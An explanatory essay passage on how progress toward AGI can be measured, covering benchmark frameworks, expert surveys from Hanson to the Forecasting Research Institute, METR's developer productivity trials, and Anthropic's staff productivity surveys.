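One of the preschool tasks compares the system only with itself, not with special-purpose programs. The system has to learn to build a structure, such as a pyramid of blocks, once through imitation and reward alone and once with spoken instruction as well. It passes if the instruction makes it learn faster. Like removing parts of the system, this task measures whether one ability helps another.

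Adams and colleagues recognise that a long list of tasks encourages developers to build what they call a "big switch statement", a collection of specialised programs with a simple rule for choosing among them. They answer that many of the tasks require learning and generalisation, so even the specialised programs would have to learn a great deal. They suggest that a system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and at 90 percent its creators could claim to be almost there. They admit that this isn't a rigorous measure. It also fits badly with an essay Goertzel co-wrote a year earlier. If synergy works as in that essay's ten-part example, a project with half its components in place would do well in none of the areas, and its score would stay near zero until the project was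 almost complete.

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework comes closer to making the opposite assumption. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. One co-author is Legg, whose machine-generated tests Tyler had cited in 2011.

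The examiners first set a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keep them private and have an independent party check them. The AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then do the tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the examiners work out what share of the adults the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten figures. A system below the human median on any of them has a significant weakness, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it, so it applies equally to OpenCog and to a language model.

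A profile of this kind is useful only if an incomplete system can score well on some faculties while it lacks others. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a weak faculty to fail at some real-world tasks but not nearly all of them, though they say researchers still need to show how each faculty affects practical work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) combines the results of human cognitive tests into one "AGI Score" from 0 to 100 percent, the kind of figure that Goertzel and Wigmore thought so elusive. Goertzel's objection to human intelligence tests applies to both schemes, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. The problem is smaller for a profile because it reports the ten results separately.

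The tests are still incomplete. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four and of executive functions, and the competition has since awarded the prizes. The gap in learning matters most for judging an early project, because Loosemore and Goertzel both eventually wanted to watch systems learn.

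### What language models imply for the argument

In 2011, a reader named Josh Jordan proposed a measure of progress that looks much better now than it did then. He asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress text as much as possible, wasn't a good test. Goertzel replied that contestants could make small gains by tweaking the statistics of existing compressors, which wouldn't lead to anything interesting, and that intermediate progress might not be feasible.

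Compressing text and predicting it are mathematically the same problem. A program that gives the next word a probability p can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Language models first learn to predict the next word, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that this requires a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Improving statistical models of text turned out to lead to broad ability, and the intermediate progress was both feasible and measurable.

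By 2026 a single language model could also do much of what the essay had reserved for special-purpose programs. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on operating a computer and 41.4 percent on automating business tasks. On the assumptions of the ten-part example, an incomplete system shouldn't be able to produce intermediate scores like these on such different tests.

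ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose goals and rules players must work out by experiment, comes close to the test that Goertzel described in 2011. According to Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent before Astra reached 99.9. This looks like the jump that Goertzel predicted. But Astra reached 99.9 percent only with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. With the standard software, its best score was 62.7 percent, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its scores rose from 17.5 percent as the effort setting increased. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so early scores are likely to be low whatever the path to AGI looks like. ARC Prize doesn't treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

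Goertzel can reply that language models are not partial AGI. In his 2026 appeal, he calls them a possible component and lists what he thinks they lack, including lasting memory and the ability to inspect their own reasoning. After trying Astra, he told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it had no creative spark. That judgement is hard to reconcile with another result in the AGI Society's report. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof.

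The reply also creates a problem for Goertzel's argument. If language models are partial AGI, at least one route to AGI produces strong, measurable results along the way. If they aren't, a program can do well on a very wide range of tests without being on the way to AGI. That would support his point that tests can mislead, but his own project would still have no results to compare with those of language models.

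An anonymous reader of the 2011 essay suggested that progress might be hard to measure for a design that relied on synergy, as OpenCog's did, but not for other approaches. The record since then fits this suggestion better than it fits Goertzel and Wigmore's general claim. A project that expects results only once all its parts work together can still be right, but its funders don't get the early evidence that a more gradual approach would give them.

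## Researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come

When a project's results can't show how far it is from its goal, an observer can ask people who have spent their careers in the field. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, began doing this in 2012. He asked himself and a few long-serving attendees of a conference on probability in AI what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in twenty years, and whether the pace had noticeably risen. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson answered 5 to 10 percent with no noticeable acceleration, and the others roughly agreed.

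Over the next five years he put the same questions to experts he met at conferences and private events. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

### From a fraction to a date

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, it needs T/f years in total. A field that covers 5 percent in 20 years needs 400 years, with 380 still to go. One that covers 10 percent in the same time needs 200 years, with 180 to go. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

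The answer changes greatly if the pace is rising. If the pace doubles every twenty years, a field that covered 5 percent of the distance in the first twenty years covers 10 percent in the next twenty, then 20, then 40. The total time is T × log₂(1 + 1/f), where T is the doubling time and f is the fraction covered in the first T years. Here that is about 88 years.

| Pace | Years left after covering 5% in 20 years | Years left after covering 10% in 20 years |
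|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |

Raising the estimate of a field's progress from 5 to 10 percent halves the wait if the pace is constant, but shortens it by only nine years if the pace doubles every ten years. Hanson's second question, about acceleration, therefore matters more than his first.

A percentage estimate of progress also depends on the scale used. A quantity that doubles every year goes from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, but after five years it has reached only 32, about 3 percent of the distance. Someone who extrapolated that 3 percent at a constant pace would expect to wait another 160 years instead of five. Katja Grace (2015), who leads the research group AI Impacts, suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson's respondents might be mixing scales in this way, expecting steady exponential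 growth but not thinking of it as acceleration. If so, an answer of "no acceleration" doesn't justify extrapolating their percentages at a constant pace.

### How many of Hanson's respondents saw acceleration

AI Impacts has published two conflicting accounts of the answers. Its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that only one respondent had observed acceleration, while its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports that 44 percent of those who answered the question had. The individual answers explain the difference.

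| Year | Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | No change |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | No change |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | No change |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
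| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster |

AI Impacts published the first account in December 2014, when Dollar's was the only positive answer out of five. Hanson collected four more answers in 2015 and 2016, three of them positive, bringing the total to four out of nine, or 44 percent. AI Impacts added the new rows to its table but didn't update the sentence above it. The 44 percent figure is correct for the full set of answers, but it counts each row as one answer, and the first row represents several people who all saw no change.

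Kelley had seen acceleration only in the last two or three years, and Kautz and Legault only in the last five, so all three placed its start between about 2011 and 2013. Their answers are compatible with those of the people who saw no change in 2012, and with the spread of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in those years. But three people from three different fields are very weak evidence.

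Other respondents didn't comment on pace, and their estimates of how far their fields had come varied widely. Thore Husfeldt thought that work on explanations people can understand had come less than 0.5 percent of the way. Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20 percent, and Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) were already past human level twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig gave no percentage but said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable.

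Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, objected in a 2016 review that Hanson asked people he happened to meet rather than choosing respondents by an objective rule. Grace added that Hanson asked in conversation and the answers matched his own, so he may have led people to answer modestly or agree with him.

### What a six-year career can show

A larger survey in 2016 avoided both problems. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Of those asked about pace, 67 percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10 percent said the first half. The median career was six years.

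The typical respondent was therefore comparing 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. People who worked through both periods can reasonably judge which one brought more progress. But one comparison can't show whether the pace has been rising for decades or whether the field had three unusually good years. Respondents may also remember recent results better, or have joined the field because it was advancing quickly.

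Even if the researchers remembered perfectly, the 67 percent is compatible with a constant doubling time. The question didn't specify a scale for measuring progress, and under steady exponential growth the second half of any career brings the larger absolute gain.

Short careers don't explain the whole result, however. AI Impacts found that most respondents in every experience group reported acceleration, including the group with at least twenty years in their field, though that group had only eight people.

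Later surveys had similar results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report that 56 percent of respondents in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023 thought progress was faster in the second half of their time in their area, while 18 and 17 percent thought it was faster in the first half. The median time in the area was five years, so the typical 2023 respondent had started after the 2016 survey. Most researchers therefore saw acceleration in each of two largely separate periods. Either the pace rose in both, or researchers tend to rate recent work more highly whenever they are asked.

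### Thirty-six years or 372

The 2016 survey also asked Hanson's first question, but about each respondent's time in the field instead of a fixed twenty years. AI Impacts extrapolated both sets of answers at a constant pace. Counting from 2020, the median wait was 372 years for Hanson's respondents and 36 years for the 2016 survey's. The 372-year figure matches a 2012 estimate that the field had come 5 percent of the way in twenty years. At that pace the whole distance would take 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

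Much of the tenfold gap comes from experience.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Hanson's survey, about 20 years or more | About 15 | 372 years |

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the gap between veterans' and newcomers' estimates. Most of the progress may have been recent, or newcomers may overrate what they have seen. To illustrate the first, suppose a field covers 2 percent of the distance in fifteen years and another 8 percent in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years reports 10 percent, which implies a wait of 180 years at the same average pace. A newcomer who saw only the last five reports about 8 percent of the distance that remained on arrival, which implies a wait of 56 years. Both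 describe the field accurately, and they disagree only because the pace rose. The survey can't rule out the second explanation, but acceleration would produce such a gap.

Another problem with the 372-year figure is that it assumes AI will keep its past pace, which depended on fast-growing computing power. Hardware that improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, would become about 10⁶⁵ times as cost-effective over 372 years, which no physical computer could approach. The straight-line projection therefore implies that researchers would still need centuries even with an impossible amount of computing power.

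In 2015, Grace wondered why people expected human-level AI within thirty or forty years but reported so little progress toward it. The larger surveys suggest that the mismatch came mostly from Hanson's sample. In 2016, asking directly for a date gave the same median as the extrapolation, 36 years from 2020. In 2023, asking directly gave 24 years and the extrapolation gave 19.

### How easily the answers move

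Agreement between two methods is less reassuring because the answers have been unstable. Researchers in all three large surveys estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which they gave this a 50 percent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the next, about fourteen months later.

The thirteen-year shift may have been reasonable, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and people should change their minds when they see surprising evidence. New participants don't explain the change, because the organisers found that 2023 respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022 held much the same views as the full 2023 sample. But if one eventful year can take thirteen years off the forecast, the 2022 respondents can't have known much about the date.

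News can't explain the other discrepancy. In 2023 the organisers asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That group said 2116, almost seventy years after the date the other group gave for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The occupations group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

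Smaller changes in wording also affected the estimates. Respondents who were asked when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task put that date 17 years away. The answers implied 34 years when other respondents were asked how likely this was by particular years.

### Forecasts against events

The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would manage particular tasks. They gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input within 27 years, according to the 2024 preprint of the same paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. AI reached this milestone in just under three years, when OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

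The achievement closely matches the survey's wording. Respondents had to imagine a system that receives a list of unsolved problems and solves one. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had its model work on all six remaining prize problems, which took about 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this proof came from a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude, so it fits the condition about human input less well.

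A 50 percent chance by 2050 still allows some chance by 2026, and it would be unfair to judge a survey of 39 tasks by its largest miss. Researchers also haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, they moved their forecasts for 15 to later dates.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the organization's October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods. Newer estimates come from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expected year is 2050. This looks no earlier than the 2023 survey's 2047, but the dates aren't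 directly comparable because the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

The panel's short-range forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. On a set of hard programming problems, experts had predicted 14 percent accuracy in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey on those problems closed, though that score covers only one quarter's problems, and the set changes over time.

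People who took part in an open forecasting exercise for 2025 did better. They were about right on benchmark scores and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later had forecast the year about equally well, so skill at predicting next year's scores doesn't show who is right about AGI.

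Surveys are useful partly because no other method is clearly better. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, but argue that their familiarity with the technology still makes them some of the best people to ask. Averaging many guesses can also cancel individual errors, though not a bias that everyone shares. Enthusiasts did not dominate the 2023 sample, even though only 15 percent of those invited took part. Just 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive.

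Surveys are also better suited to asking whether the last three years brought more progress than the three before than to asking when AGI will arrive. Researchers can answer the first question from experience, but the second requires knowing how much work remains. The first question would be much more useful if organisers specified the scale and asked the same people every year. The Forecasting Research Institute already returns to its panel. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which can't be due to a change in who took part, because the same people answered both times. Surveys of staff inside AI companies could also follow the same people, though they usually ask how much AI speeds up the respondent's own work.

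## How well developers judge their own speed

In 2025 METR compared software developers' judgements of their own speed with recorded times, and found that developers who believed AI had made them faster had worked more slowly. They misjudged this even though they finish tasks every day and know roughly how long each one took. That experience might seem to make them better placed to judge their own speed than AI researchers are to judge their field's progress.

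### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had worked on their programs for an average of five years, and the programs averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

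Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first matters because developers with AI might otherwise divide their work into more pieces and appear to achieve more. The coin flip makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average, so a clear difference in time probably comes from AI.

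The developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. On the AI tasks they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before each task | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
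| 34 experts in economics | 39% shorter |
| 54 experts in machine learning | 38% shorter |
| Recorded times | 19% longer |

The last figure comes from the equation log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε. T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is random error. Including F corrects for any difference in difficulty that remained after the coin flip. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a 19 percent increase in time corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Developers reported their own times, but screen recordings gave nearly the same slowdown, 25 percent compared with 24 percent from the reported times for the same tasks.

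The study had only sixteen developers, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The effect of practice is unclear. The one developer who seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor worked about 25 percent faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that he had over 100 hours' experience, and including his tasks reduced the speedup to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues think AI did badly partly because the programs were large and the developers knew them well. They also expected better tools to speed up the same people. The slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools, and is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

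The gap between belief and measurement is likely to matter for longer than the slowdown itself. Developers who think AI cut the time a job took by 20 percent, when it added 19 percent, overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5. They were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so they evidently didn't notice the slowdown.

The developers misjudged AI's average effect on their speed, but they were good at predicting which tasks would take longer and which suited AI. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. AI also didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (at least a third).

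The published averages also suggest that the developers, after five years on the same code, predicted their unaided work well and that nearly all of their error concerned work with AI. Tasks took 2.0 hours on average, and those with AI took 34 percent longer than those without, before any correction for difficulty. Based on these rounded figures, a task without AI took roughly 100 minutes, close to the 106 that developers had forecast. A task with AI took about 135 minutes, against a forecast of 87.

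### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new developers and newer tools. It published the results in February (METR, 2026) but warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
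| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks they understate how much time AI saved. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks off their lists to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

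If developers withhold tasks that suit AI, a trial can understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or 25 percent. If the developer withholds three of those five tasks, the trial covers seven tasks, and AI cuts their total from 14 hours to 12, or 14 percent.

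This argument assumes that developers withhold the tasks AI speeds up most, and people who misjudged AI's average effect might also misjudge which tasks those are. But in the first trial they knew which tasks suited AI, which supports METR's view that the true saving was larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The February follow-up called the same data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. The more cautious description seems right, especially because some developers had several AI agents working at once and couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

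Nobody knows whether developers have become better judges of their own speed since early 2025. Finding out would require comparing their estimates with reliable measurements, and the developers who rely most on AI are now the hardest to measure.

### Why practice doesn't correct the error

Calibration is how closely people's estimates match later measurements. People become well calibrated by making many estimates and soon finding out how each one turned out. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain knows the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days given that chance.

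A developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours can't tell whether it would have taken three hours or 90 minutes without it. Repeating the task by hand wouldn't settle the question, because the developer would already know the solution. Only an average over many tasks can reveal the effect, and hardly anyone collects one. The trial's participants had worked with AI for weeks before METR could tell them that it had slowed them down.

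AI also changes which tasks people do. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided that by the time each person had spent. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But in a closer look at one person's work, about 47 percent of the estimated hours were for tasks the person wouldn't have done without AI, so AI didn't save them those hours.

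A large speedup on some tasks doesn't carry over to the whole day. If a researcher works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. METR therefore treats its range as a soft upper bound. It also asked several of the staff to estimate their own daily speedup, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated figures. People's estimates of their own speed are therefore not always higher than other measures, though in this case the language model's estimates of how long the work would take without AI were probably too high.

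Developers may also mistake ease for speed. One participant in the 2025 trial said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers working with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the results. Two hours of that may be less tiring than 100 minutes of programming. Easier work has value even when it isn't faster, and 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the study.

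Incentives can bias the answers further. Staff at an AI company may want their product to look useful, or safely limited when the company is assessing its dangers. But this bias can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues offered the outside experts money for accurate forecasts, and the experts overestimated AI even more than the developers did.

### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long their own work will take when no AI is involved, even if they know that similar tasks have overrun. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses.

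| Students' estimates and result | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic forecast | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The average thesis took a week longer than the students' average worst-case estimate, and only about 30 percent of the students finished in the time they had predicted. Buehler and colleagues found that people make such predictions by imagining the work step by step instead of recalling how long earlier work took. People don't underestimate others' completion times in the same way, perhaps because they can't picture someone else's plan in such detail.

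The planning fallacy doesn't by itself explain the misjudged speed-up, because underestimating both times by the same proportion leaves the speed-up unchanged. If a developer forecasts 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, and both take a third longer, the times are 80 and 60 minutes, and AI still saves a quarter. The developers in the METR trial also made their second estimate after finishing the work, so it wasn't a forecast.

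Developers' errors in judging their own speed directly affect a project's dates, as with OpenCog's missed roadmap. A thesis supervisor whose earlier students took an average of 55.5 days after predicting 33.9 could multiply each new forecast by about 1.6. No AGI project has been finished to provide such a factor, so an early one has to use its own record on smaller milestones. If those have taken twice as long as planned, it should double the time it forecasts for the next one.

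### Anthropic's staff surveys

As trials become harder to run, AI companies can still ask their employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes estimated increases of 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent (a doubling of productivity).

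Only 16 people took part, so each answer had a large effect on the mean. If just one person answered 700 percent, the other 15 averaged about 115 percent.

Anthropic reported that with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, staff were on average about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. This average was a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very high answers. For example, the geometric mean of 1 and 16 is 4, while their ordinary mean is 8.5. But it can't remove an error that most respondents share. Dividing 4 by the factor of 1.5 from METR's trial would give about 2.7, but that factor comes from 16 other people using much weaker tools, and nobody knows whether it applies to Anthropic's staff.

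METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticised the Opus 4.6 survey. The review dealt mainly with a different question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic had used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research. METR thought 16 responses were too few, and pointed out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

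METR also found the survey's wording leading. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people still gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

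Following up only the high answers can only lower the result, even if nobody pressures the respondents. METR had no reason to think anyone had. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that judgment on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to after three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed them with the respondents, but this time it left them as they were.

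### What "four times as productive" could mean

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a more basic objection in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He argues that readers can't interpret the 4x figure because Anthropic didn't explain what it meant by productivity, and he distinguishes four possible meanings.

A hypothetical working week shows how much they differ. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours on work that AI doesn't affect and 10 hours directing an AI system, which writes code that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Twenty of those 60 hours are necessary work. The other 40 are extras that the engineer wouldn't otherwise have built, and together they are worth only five hours of ordinary work.

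| Meaning | Result for this week |
|---|---|
| How much longer the same work would have taken without AI | 90 hours instead of 40, or 2.25 times |
| How much faster staff without AI would have to work to be equally productive | 55 hours' worth in 40, or about 1.4 times |
| How many times as many staff without AI would be equally productive | More than 1.4 times, because extra people have to coordinate |
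| What share of the work AI did | 60 of 90 hours, or 67 percent |

Someone could even turn the last figure into a threefold speed-up by reasoning that people did only a third of the work, yet all of these numbers describe the same week. The share of code that AI writes is just as hard to convert into a speed-up.

Greenblatt considers the second meaning the most informative. He guessed, with low confidence, that the figure for Anthropic was about 1.55 times. If he believed it was 4 times, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Anthropic later released more information about the survey, which he welcomed.

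Other evidence confirms that the wording matters. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about their speed and about the value of their work to themselves, their team or its leaders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. A researcher might use AI to build a website in four hours that would have taken 120. If those four hours are a tenth of the working week and AI doesn't affect the rest, the week's speed-up is 3.9 times (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the researcher gains very little from having the website.

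Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. This is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed at the time, but not to what METR measured. However, most of the 349 respondents were doing other kinds of work. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is also unlikely to be representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

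METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff gave lower, more accurate estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may also have lowered their estimates too far, or AI may help less with their work. If METR's explanation is right, hearing about other people's errors can help someone judge their own speed more accurately.

### What insiders know

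Insiders' estimates are still useful. When Anthropic published its figure, outsiders couldn't use Mythos Preview freely and had to guess from the behaviour of weaker models. Despite his criticism, Greenblatt considers the views of employees, managers and leaders among the best available evidence of AI's effect inside a company.

Insiders also see failures that don't show up in test scores. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't replace its researchers mainly because staff had used it every day and watched it make mistakes. In one session, a user asked for a tutorial and kept finding errors in it, even after telling the model to check its facts. Anthropic called its conclusion an informed judgement and said the basis for it was hard to make clear to outsiders, because the model did so well on tasks that were easy to define and score.

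There is good reason to trust employees when they describe what a model did, such as finishing a task or needing four corrections, because they were there. Estimating how long a month's work would have taken without the model is much harder, and being inside the company doesn't help.

First impressions can mislead insiders too. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Investigations like these give staff feedback they usually lack. But Anthropic mostly checked claims of success, so it was less likely to find cases where staff had underrated the model.

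### How to make self-reports more useful

A survey should first state what respondents have to estimate. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", which specifies output per hour but doesn't distinguish important work from extras. METR prefers to ask how long people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asks how many copies of themselves, working without AI, it would take to replace them. If someone answers 2 to one question and 10 to the other, at least one answer is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are reliable, because people can be consistently wrong.

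METR also recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity, since they may judge an employee's gains more objectively. The thesis study gives some support for this, because people were less optimistic about others than about themselves. But the experts in METR's first trial estimated less accurately than the developers, so an outside judge needs to know the actual work. Greenblatt would rather question a few employees who have thought carefully about what a speed-up means, and would like an outside organisation to run the same survey at several companies.

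The easiest improvement is to survey the same people repeatedly. METR's respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026 and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. If METR asks them again then, it can compare each person's forecast with their new estimate. This would show whether the forecasts matched their later impressions, but not whether either was accurate.

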